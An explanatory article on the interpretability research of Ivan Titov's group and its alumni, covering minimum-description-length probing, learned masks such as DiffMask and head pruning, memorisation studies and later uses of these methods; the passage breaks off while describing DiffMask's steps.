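# Ivan Titov's influence on interpretability through his students and collaborators

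## Who worked with Titov, and where did they take interpretability?

Ivan Titov is a professor of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, at the University of Edinburgh and the University of Amsterdam. Between 2019 and 2021, he and his students and collaborators published three methods for studying neural networks. They measured how well a network encodes a property of language by counting the bits needed to transmit that property's labels. They trained on/off switches to find which inputs and components a network relies on. They also trained one network to change a single fact stored in another. Later interpretability and safety researchers worked on the same problems, but how much they drew on the group's work varies by method.

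Titov came to interpretability from parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure. According to his *Bio*, he studied applied mathematics in St Petersburg, took his doctorate in Geneva in 2008, spent a year as a postdoc with Dan Roth at the University of Illinois, and led a research group at Saarland University until 2013. He joined Amsterdam that year and Edinburgh in 2017, and is now a full professor at both. His home page sorts his research into five themes. Under "Interpretability and trust" he lists "differentiable masking, representation analysis, chain-of-thought faithfulness, controllability". Chain-of-thought faithfulness is whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. His theme on knowledge in large language models (LLMs) includes "editing without retraining, unlearning, memorisation, knowledge offloading". The other three themes are sparsity,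 post-training methods and communication between models. His earlier interests include machine translation, which helps explain why so much of the group's early interpretability research looked inside translation models.

### The basic tools

Training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what a neural network does. Because people don't write the network's rules by hand, they can't simply look them up afterwards. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes and why it produced a particular output. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers to represent each token. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens,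 and a feed-forward part, made up of neurons, processes each token separately.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a frozen model's representations. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain that information in some form, though the model may not use it. An attribution is a score for how much an input or internal component contributed to an output. Attributions must be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. An explanation can look sensible to people without being faithful. A mask is a set of on/off gates that determine which inputs or components keep their values and which ones the researcher replaces. If the output stays the same with most gates off, the gates left on show which inputs or components the model needed. Knowledge editing means changing a model's parameters to change one fact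 without changing its other outputs. For example, after an edit to the name of a country's prime minister, the model should still give the right capital.

### Lena Voita and Rico Sennrich

Voita did her PhD at Edinburgh under Titov and Rico Sennrich. She and Titov wrote the 2020 paper on description length, and they worked with Sennrich and others to study which attention heads can be removed from a translation model. Her thesis, *Methods for natural language processing*, compares neural models with older statistical translation systems, which had separate components for fluency, word translation and word order that people could inspect individually. Neural models learn everything together, and Voita looked for counterparts to those components inside them.

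One such counterpart is the balance between the source sentence and the words a translation model has already produced, since each new token depends on both. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this balance with a variant of layerwise relevance propagation, an attribution method that redistributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. The shares of the source and the earlier output therefore add up to one, so the method gives proportions, whereas many attribution methods give only an abstract importance score. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated their contributions on fewer tokens. During training, the balance went through several distinct stages rather than moving steadily in one direction.

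The same three researchers then identified what the model was learning at each stage. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (2021), they found that a translation model first learns to write plausible text in the target language, then approaches word-by-word translation, and only later learns complicated changes of word order. They found the same sequence in several models and language pairs. This helped them choose a better teacher model for a translation model that produces its words in parallel.

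Voita continued to study source contributions at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where she worked from 2022 to 2024. A hallucinated translation is detached from its source, so a low source contribution should reveal it. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita, Barrault and colleagues, 2023) tested this and doubled detection accuracy for the most severe cases. Using an external model to compare the meaning of source and translation worked better still. But *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita, Lam and colleagues, 2023), which annotated hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions, found that conclusions from a single language pair mostly did not hold at that scale.

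Her later papers moved from translation to general language models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each feed-forward neuron activated, so the analysis could run on a single graphics processor. In the early layers, many neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others responded to one token or short sequence. As expected, these neurons promoted likely next tokens, but they also removed information about the token that had triggered them. The researchers knew of no earlier example of a mechanism that specialises in removing information. Other neurons responded mainly to a token's position in the text, though less explicitly in larger models.

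A second line of work at FAIR concerned circuits, the small sets of connected components that suffice for a given behaviour. Researchers often look for circuits by activation patching: they run a model on matched prompts, copy internal values from one run into another, and see whether the answer changes. The need to design these prompts limits which behaviours they can study. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead used attribution to build a graph of the important connections behind any prediction, in one forward pass. In Meta's Llama 2, they found some heads that were important across many kinds of input, including heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word. Other components specialised in code or multilingual text. Attribution estimates a component's importance without intervening on it, so patching remains the more direct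 causal test. Voita and three colleagues also released the *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), an open-source program for this kind of analysis that traces a prediction back to individual heads and neurons.

Voita writes on her own page that she was at FAIR from 2022 to 2024 and has been on sabbatical since 2025. Meta AI's *Elena Voita* profile and Titov's lab page still list her as a research scientist at Meta AI. Her own account is probably more accurate because it gives dates.

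Sennrich, her other supervisor, is a professor at the University of Zurich. He co-wrote nearly all of the group's analyses of translation models, and some of his current students work on related questions. One, Semenov, studies how multilingual language models represent facts and is interested in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal mechanisms.

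### The Amsterdam students and Wilker Aziz

Most of the work on masks and editing came from Amsterdam, and Wilker Aziz contributed to much of it. He co-wrote the group's 2019 paper on classifiers with learned gates, the 2020 paper on masks across layers and the 2021 paper on editing facts. He also helped supervise two of the three Amsterdam doctoral students discussed here. The student projects on his page are mostly about probabilistic models of text. One is on rationale extraction, in which a classifier must pick out the part of a text that justifies its decision.

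Jasmijn Bastings defended her Amsterdam thesis in October 2020. The university's record lists Khalil Sima'an as supervisor and Titov and Aziz as assistant supervisors. She had already written the 2019 paper on learned gates with both assistant supervisors. Of all the Amsterdam students, she stayed closest to the question of whether explanations are faithful. Many researchers had been treating attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a head draws from each token, as explanations of a model's output. Bastings and Katja Filippova objected in a 2020 paper, *The elephant in the interpretability room*, and argued for saliency methods instead. These methods score each input by its effect on the final output, whereas an attention weight describes one step inside the network, which later steps may undo or leave unused.

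Researchers who prefer saliency methods still have to choose among them, which is hard because nobody normally knows which words a model relied on. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings and four colleagues proposed a way to test the methods. They add an otherwise meaningless cue to the training texts and tie it to one label. A model can then learn to classify by the cue alone, and if it does, a faithful method should rank the cue at the top. A year later she joined Mor Geva, Filippova and Amir Globerson in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, a study of how models retrieve the kind of facts that knowledge-editing methods are meant to change. Bastings works at Google DeepMind and lists gender bias and gender-fair language technology alongside interpretability on her own page. One of her 2024 papers presents a dataset for evaluating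 misgendering in translation.

Nicola De Cao worked on all of the group's mask papers from 2020 and 2021 and was first author of the editing paper. Titov and Aziz supervised his thesis, *Entity Centric Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, which he defended in May 2024. As the title suggests, his main subject was entities (the people, places and things that a text mentions). The thesis abstract opens with Entity-GCN, a model that answers questions by reasoning over a graph of entity mentions from several documents. De Cao is now at Google DeepMind too. The publication list on Titov's University of Amsterdam page includes no joint paper by the two after 2021, and interpretability seems to have been a short, productive part of a career spent mostly on other topics.

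Michael Schlichtkrull has more clearly left the field. He earned his doctorate in June 2021, with Titov as supervisor and Willem Zuidema as assistant supervisor, according to the University of Amsterdam's record, *M.S. Schlichtkrull, 1990*. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on masks and led its extension to graph neural networks, which compute over nodes and the links between them. He then spent two years as a postdoc working on automated fact-checking with Andreas Vlachos, according to Vlachos's *team* page, and became a lecturer at Queen Mary University of London. His Queen Mary profile, *Dr Michael Schlichtkrull*, lists interpretability as a secondary interest, and he was still publishing on fact-checking in 2026. In a talk, *In Models we Trust*, he argued that models should judge the reliability of the documents they retrieve, as a human expert would, because malicious people can plant false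 ones.

### Verna Dankers and the location of memorised examples

Of the group's members, Dankers has won the most formal recognition for interpretability work. Titov and Christopher Lucas supervised her Edinburgh thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (2025). In July 2026 it won the Dissertation Award of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP. She has since moved to Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, according to Titov's *Lab* page.

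A model memorises when it stores a particular training example instead of deriving the answer from a general pattern. Researchers used to treat this as a symptom of overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on anything new. Dankers starts from the view that some memorisation helps a model generalise, while some concerns examples that nobody wants it to retain. Language requires both memorisation and generalisation. Speakers build most sentences compositionally, deriving the meaning of the whole from its parts and their arrangement, but they have to memorise the meaning of idioms such as "kick the bucket".

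Dankers first asked which examples models memorise. With Titov and Dieuwke Hupkes, she placed translation examples from several language pairs on a "memorisation map", using measures that give each example a degree of memorisation rather than a yes or no. They found that features of the examples could predict memorisation. They also used the map to study how the heavily memorised examples affected the model's performance.

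The next question was where in the network memorisation happens, and earlier answers conflicted. Research on image classifiers had suggested that lower layers learn general features while deeper layers specialise and memorise. Work on language models suggested the opposite, but most of it dealt with memorised facts. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) extended the evidence to 12 language classification tasks. The examples of interest in such tasks are atypical ones, whose labels a model could hardly infer from the general pattern. They applied four localisation techniques, which was sensible because the answer might depend on the technique.

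They found that memorisation built up gradually through the network, with no layer at which generalising stopped and memorising began. The pattern varied with the task. The image-classification hypothesis holds only with qualifications. In her thesis, Dankers concludes more broadly that models implement memorisation over a range of layers and that the capacity to memorise is intertwined with the capacity to generalise.

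Dankers's evidence suggests that memorised material is spread across a model's layers. Altering a single layer to remove it would probably miss part of it and damage useful abilities. Her experiments used classification and translation models, however, and only separate tests could show whether a large general-purpose model stores something like a telephone number in the same dispersed way.

The second half of the thesis uses idioms as a test case because a model has to memorise their meaning. Dankers tracked when translation models learned to translate idioms during training, and monitored their compositional abilities at the same time. In pretrained models, she separated paraphrases of an idiom from word-for-word translations, then compared the attention patterns and changes in representations between the two. The models still had trouble composing familiar parts in new ways and recognising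 when not to compose.

Dankers also helped use models' internal representations to find their weaknesses. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) clustered the internal representations of hate speech detectors and used the clusters to split the data into training and test sets. Four pretrained models failed catastrophically on the test sets. Splits based on one model's representations also caused other models to fail. No obvious surface property of the texts explained the failures, which suggests that a person reading the data would not have predicted them.

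### The group's recent work on explanations

Titov's current students and postdocs are still testing whether explanations can be trusted. Pedro Ferreira, a PhD student supervised by Titov and Aziz, won an Outstanding Paper award at the Actionable Interpretability Workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. He and his supervisors also studied explanation regularisation, which trains text classifiers to rely on the words that people consider relevant. An attribution technique scores each input word, and an extra term in the training loss penalises the classifier when those scores disagree with the words that human annotators have marked. Earlier researchers had reported that such classifiers do better on data unlike their training data, and the natural explanation was that the classifiers had learned to use the right words.

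Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether explanation regularisation improves performance on unfamiliar data by making classifiers rely more on plausible words. They used attribution techniques other than the one in the training loss, because a classifier can learn to satisfy one particular score without changing much about how it decides. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the method's effect on reliance, and that stronger reliance on the plausible words did not seem to cause the better performance. This negative result is useful because it distinguishes making a model's explanations look right from making the model work the right way.

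Other recent papers use attribution to find components and then remove them. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) studied why models given a few worked examples in the prompt sometimes copy an answer from them instead of inferring the pattern. They built a synthetic task that exposes the copying and located the neurons responsible with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Pruning those neurons improved results on a varied set of tasks without harming the model's general abilities. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on three models that process both images and text, covering 25 cultural groups. Switching off selected neurons hurt answers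 about one culture far more than answers about others. The neurons clustered in particular layers, which varied by model.

Masaru Isonuma, a former member who is now an assistant professor at Tohoku University, traced models' behaviour back to their training data. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) made a model unlearn one training dataset at a time, by adjusting its parameters to raise its error on that dataset, and measured how much its predictions changed. A second version, which needs less computation, unlearns the test examples and checks which training datasets the model then makes more errors on. Both methods estimated the influence of pretraining data on toxic, biased and untruthful output much more accurately than existing methods.

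Reuse of a training objective, a task definition or code shows influence, because the later work would have looked different without the earlier work. Citation counts don't settle how far the group's three ideas spread, since a citation shows only that later researchers knew of the work and chose to mention it. The alumni's jobs and later papers don't settle it either. Adoption by people with no tie to the group is stronger evidence than reuse by its own members, such as Voita, who was extending her own research when she applied the source's share of a prediction to hallucination detection.

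## How did description length become a test of what a model encodes?

Voita and Titov's work on description length grew out of a flaw in ordinary probing. Researchers take a probe's high accuracy as evidence that the representations encode a property, but a probe with enough parameters and examples can learn the task by itself, and its accuracy is then little evidence of what the model encodes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the size of this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They compared part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with a meaningless version they called a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can get the tags right only by memorising each word's tag. On representations from ELMo, a language model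 released in 2018, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe did almost as well on the real tags (97.2%) but much worse on the random ones (71.2%).

Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity and proposed using it to choose and interpret probes. The choice of score could change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity.

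Zhang and Bowman had found in 2018 that probes also did surprisingly well on networks with random weights. They saw a clear advantage for trained networks only when they cut the probe's training data. Both remedies required researchers to adjust the probe until the scores looked sensible. Voita (2020) objected, in a post about her work with Titov, that nobody knows whether a probe tuned on one task is still reasonable for another.

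### Counting bits instead of correct answers

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has a set of representations and their labels. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns a probability to each possible label, a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. A label with probability one quarter takes two bits, and one with probability close to one takes almost none. The total over all labels is the cross-entropy loss, which researchers already minimise when they train a probe.

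Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to convey that too. Accuracy doesn't measure how much this adds to the message's length. If the representations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a simple probe or a few examples will be enough, and the message will be short. Voita and Titov used two methods to account for the probe in the message's length.

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels:

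L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a representation and yᵢ its label. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on α, a probability distribution over the weights, and β is the distribution that Alice ends up with after training. The first term measures in bits how far β has moved from α, which is the cost of the probe. The second is the cost of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. A weight that can vary without much harm needs little precision, so it is cheap to send. Training minimises the two costs together. Voita and Titov's version also deletes neurons that the probe can do without, so the size of the surviving probe is a result of the experiment. (The group's learned masks also rely on sparsity, but they switch off parts of the model under study.)

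In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob begin with identical untrained probes, the same random seed and the same training procedure. She sends a first block of labels at a flat rate, and both train on it, which gives them identical trained probes. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

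K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ labels. The sum runs over all the later blocks.

An invented example has 1,000 labels, four classes and blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits per label. The later blocks take 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label with representation A, and 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with representation B.

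| Labels sent | Cost with A (bits) | Cost with B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 50 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 60 | 200 |
| 401–1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 430 | 670 |

Without any learning, the message would take 2,000 bits. The two probes end up equally good, so comparing their final scores would show no difference. B takes 240 more bits because its probe learned more slowly. Voita and Titov also split the online total into bits for the labels and bits for the probe. If a probe trained on all 1,000 labels needs 0.2 bits per label, the labels take 200 bits in both cases, and the probe accounts for the remaining 230 or 470.

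Most of these methods already existed. Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978 and the online code in 1984. Blier and Ollivier applied such codes to deep networks in 2018, and the neuron-deleting method came from Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017). Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that Yogatama and colleagues had used an online code to evaluate representations for language tasks in 2019. Voita and Titov's contribution was to recognize that shrinking the probe and cutting its data were both indirect ways of penalizing effort, and to test whether penalizing it explicitly would make the tuning unnecessary.

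### The ELMo experiments

They reused Hewitt and Liang's data and built on their code, using a larger probe with two hidden layers. Each pair of results below lists the real parts of speech first and the random tags second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
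| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context, which is ideal for memorising one tag per word. On that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took about 1.6 times as many bits to encode. Training started with 1,000 neurons in each of the probe's two hidden layers and kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

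Voita and Titov then repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length never did. Accuracy also varied enough with the random seed to change whether layer 1 or layer 2 scored higher, whereas description length clearly separated the layers. All ten settings were networks with one or two hidden layers, so description length may not be as stable with very different kinds of probe.

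The other test compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random, on seven language tasks. For part-of-speech tagging at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one, while the online code was 192 kilobits long for the trained model and 294 for the random one. The trained model nearly always had the better results, but an exception was coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), whereas the online code was clearly shorter for the trained one. The two codes usually agree, but a close result from only one of them should be treated with some caution.

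Layers 1 and 2 gave almost identical codelengths on every task in the random model, but not in the trained model. Voita and Titov connected this to their 2019 study with Sennrich, which also used information theory and concluded that the training objective determines how a transformer's representations evolve from layer to layer. In one illustration, different occurrences of the same word separate clearly by grammatical role in the last layer of a translation model's encoder, but only weakly in the last layer of a language model. A network with random weights has not been trained on any objective, so its representations do not evolve in this way.

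### Amount of information or ease of extraction?

A month after Voita and Titov released their paper, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) drew a nearly opposite lesson from information theory in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, or how much a representation reduces uncertainty about the label. In theory, an imperfect probe can only underestimate this quantity, so they argued that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

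They also objected to control tasks. The ideal probe for random tags is a lookup table, so probes that are bad at memorising score higher on selectivity, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later gave a practical reason to doubt control tasks. It tested a probe that prompts the pretrained model, and the probe reached 74.5% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests. This problem affects MDL probing less because Voita and Titov used control tasks only to check their measure, never to choose a probe.

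Mutual information has its own awkward consequence. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the representations the language model BERT computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. BERT computes them from the sentence alone, and two different sentences will practically never produce the same ones, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. This holds even if BERT has learned no grammar. Whitney and colleagues make the same point with an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if nobody has the resources to break the code.

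Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a model might make grammar easier to extract, and they urged others to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. In the published version of their paper, Voita and Titov replied that description length already measures it. The number of bits needed to encode the labels is related to mutual information, and the number needed to encode the probe measures the effort of extraction. This is a good answer because it explains how a trained and an untrained network can contain the same information and still differ in an important way. However, the result depends on the kind of probe, which Alice and Bob have to agree on before they start, because information that is easy for one kind to extract may be hard for another.

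### Dataset size, memorised test items and unused information

Whitney and colleagues found that the ranking of representations can also depend on the size of the dataset. Description length ranked ELMo's layer 0 first with 461 part-of-speech examples, but layer 1 first with 474,838. A small dataset favours a representation that gives quick, mediocre results, because the data run out before a better one can make up for its higher loss early on. They proposed fixing a target loss, ε, in advance. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε as the probe learns, and sample complexity counts the examples the probe needs to reach ε. If the data run out before the probe reaches ε, both measures give a lower bound rather than a premature ranking.

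This objection limits what a codelength means outside its dataset. It matters less for the comparison of real and random tags, because both tasks used the same words and the same number of labels. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the older measures may be the right choice in other settings.

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) questioned whether a new measure was needed. They examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data, often with only one label. In one part-of-speech dataset, a probe could answer 97% of the test items from memory. When they removed those items, a linear probe scored 83% with BERT and 25% with a randomly initialised BERT. Accuracy alone now separated the two, and they concluded that MDL probes may be unnecessary for large datasets, though they did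 not intend a general criticism of the method.

Their results do suggest that bad test sets caused much of the original problem. But filtering works only for shortcuts that a researcher has thought of, and some datasets still showed almost no gap afterwards. When predicting whether two words are grammatically linked, the linear probe scored 64% with BERT and 63% with the random version. Their theoretical argument is weaker. It uses a classical approximation in which the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends only on its number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and so would be the same for any representation. In Voita and Titov's experiments, probes of the same initial size ended up needing very different numbers of bits.

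None of these measures can show whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from BERT's representations and checking whether the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not hurt word prediction when BERT could see the word it was predicting. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property hurt word prediction.

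Elazar and colleagues tested probe accuracy, but the objection also applies to description length, because a short code shows only that information is easy to extract. They present their method as a complement to probing. A probe first establishes that the information is present, and deleting it then shows whether the model depended on it.

### Later uses of description length

Whitney and colleagues criticised Voita and Titov's measure, but they also borrowed the most from it directly. They used Voita and Titov's implementation of the part-of-speech task, with the same probe design and settings, and followed their method of approximating a learning curve in blocks.

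The influence of MDL probing is less clear in *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), in which Perez, Kiela and Cho used description length to study datasets instead of models. They add something to the input, such as the answer to a subquestion, and check whether the labels then take fewer bits to encode. If they do, the ability to produce that addition is useful for the task. Answers to subquestions did shorten the code for a set of questions that draw on two Wikipedia passages. The benefit shrank once a model had learned the task well, which may explain why earlier studies that looked only at final performance had found little benefit. Perez, Kiela and Cho also found a gender bias in a dataset of film-review sentiment, where masculine words were more useful for predicting the labels although feminine words were more frequent. They cite Voita and Titov as earlier work on probing models, but credit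 the online code to Rissanen, Philip Dawid, and Blier and Ollivier, so their paper is better evidence for the appeal of the underlying principle than for the influence of MDL probing.

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is easier to adopt than description length because it takes one extra probe and a subtraction. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random part-of-speech tags to words and reports selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains control tasks and defines selectivity as a difference in accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to current language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run.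 The paper compares each probe with controls trained on altered labels, using AUROC, a score for how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. Three papers can't establish which approach is more common, but they show that description length has not replaced selectivity.

### From the length of labels to the length of programs

Titov and Pimentel, who had been on opposite sides of the probing dispute, both co-wrote *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses description length to examine the claim that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, its long first stage of training on text, and that later training merely brings them to the surface. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to a task, and the paper uses the word "adapted" instead to avoid confusion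 with AI safety.

Supporters of the hypothesis had offered several kinds of evidence: a model can adapt to a task with few examples, with changes to few parameters, or with only a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put these on one scale by treating each as a computer program. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

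C(T at δ) = min {length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}

A second version, C(T at δ | θ), lets the program use a model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. The difference between the two versions is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, but one that can use a language model might need only a short prompt. The hypothesis is then that pretrained models make many complex tasks solvable with short programs.

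Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and measured them, which gives an upper limit on its length. Each program was a Python script together with any compressed examples, parameters or prompts it needed. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of the tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly the size of one image file, was enough to reach strong performance. Models fresh from pretraining could also perform strongly, but typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best results. After further training, much shorter programs achieved the same performance. Even if this later training added little knowledge, it greatly reduced the information needed to draw out abilities the models already had.

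Vergara-Browne and colleagues say their measure, task complexity, is related to MDL probing but distinct from it. MDL probing measures how compactly a particular set of labels can be encoded with a model's help, whereas task complexity measures the length of the whole program needed to reach a chosen level of performance. This chosen level resembles Whitney and colleagues' target loss. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept Pimentel's argument that representations preserve everything in the input, and say this is why probing studies have concentrated on information that is easy to access.

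## How did learned masks get from translation models to circuit finding?

Elazar and colleagues deleted information from a model's representations to see whether the model depended on it. Erasure applies the same kind of test to a model's input. Researchers look for the largest set of words they can delete without changing the prediction, and attribute the prediction to the words that remain.

There are too many combinations to test them all. A 25-word sentence has more than 33 million subsets of words, and a translation encoder with 48 attention heads has about 280 trillion subsets of heads. Removing one word at a time takes much less computation, but it can mislead. If two words carry the same information, each looks unnecessary while the other is still there. Gradient descent, the usual way to search so many possibilities, makes small changes to numbers, but a mask that either keeps or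 removes each word or head can't change by a small amount.

### Gates that can close completely

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, found a way to train such switches. They wanted smaller and faster networks, not explanations. They multiplied each parameter by a random gate z and penalised the network for every gate that stayed open. The gate follows what they called the Hard Concrete distribution:

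u ~ Uniform(0, 1)

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

Here u is a random number, and the sigmoid function maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Training adjusts log α, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature β controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. The last line stretches s slightly beyond the range 0 to 1, then clips the result back to it. With the usual settings, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, any s below 1/12 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. For example, if log α = 0 and β = 0.5, drawing u = 0.1 closes the gate, 0.5 leaves it half open and 0.9 opens it fully.

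All the randomness comes from u, which training doesn't touch. For a given u, a small change in log α makes a small change in z unless z has hit one of the ends, so gradients can pass through the gate. The expected number of open gates also has an exact formula, which training can minimise directly:

E(open gates) = Σ sigmoid(log αⱼ − β log(−γ/ζ))

In the example above, each gate has a 77% chance of being at least partly open. The older alternative, REINFORCE, samples gates that are either fully on or fully off and makes the successful choices more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy and it learns slowly.

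### Rationales and attention heads

Titov's group published two uses of these gates in 2019. One was for finding rationales, the parts of a text that justify a classifier's decision. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei and colleagues had used one network to select words from a text and a second to classify the text from those words alone. They trained the two together using REINFORCE, with a penalty on the length of the selection. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced REINFORCE with stretched and clipped gates based on a different distribution, the Kumaraswamy. They also let the researcher choose what share of the text to select, with training adjusting the strength of the penalty to reach that share.

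They tested this on beer reviews that rate several aspects separately. For taste and feel in the mouth, both methods selected 7% of the words. People had marked as relevant 89.8% of the words that Bastings and colleagues' model selected, compared with 80.2% for Lei and colleagues' model. The gains on appearance and smell were under two percentage points. These figures measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. The argument for faithfulness is that the classifier sees only the selected words, although the network that selects them reads the whole review. The design also requires a new classifier, so it can't explain an existing one.

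Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, first used layerwise relevance propagation to find the important attention heads in a trained translation model. Many had a recognisable role. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some followed a grammatical relation such as that between verb and object, and one in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. To find out whether the model needed the rest, the team then put one gate on each head and trained the gates.

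The translation model needed few of its encoder heads. On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, a model with four heads scored within 0.25 points of the full model. Heads with recognisable roles tended to remain longest as others were removed, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads in every role.

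However, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the encoder's roles, but some roles still moved between encoder heads, and heads that had tracked position began to track grammar as well. The experiment therefore shows how few heads an encoder needs after some retraining, but not that the original model didn't use the other 38. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites the finding, together with a 2019 paper by Michel, Levy and Neubig, as evidence that many heads are redundant.

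### DiffMask and hindsight bias

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, turned masks into a way to explain a finished model without changing its parameters. Their method, DiffMask, works in four steps:

1. Run the model on an input x and record its output y and the hidden states (representations) at every layer.
2. Give the hidden states up to some layer to a small classifier, which predicts a gate zᵢ for each input token.
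3. Replace the tokens whose gates are closed with a learned vector b, so that the new input is x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b.
4. Run the model on x̂ and compare the new output ŷ with y.
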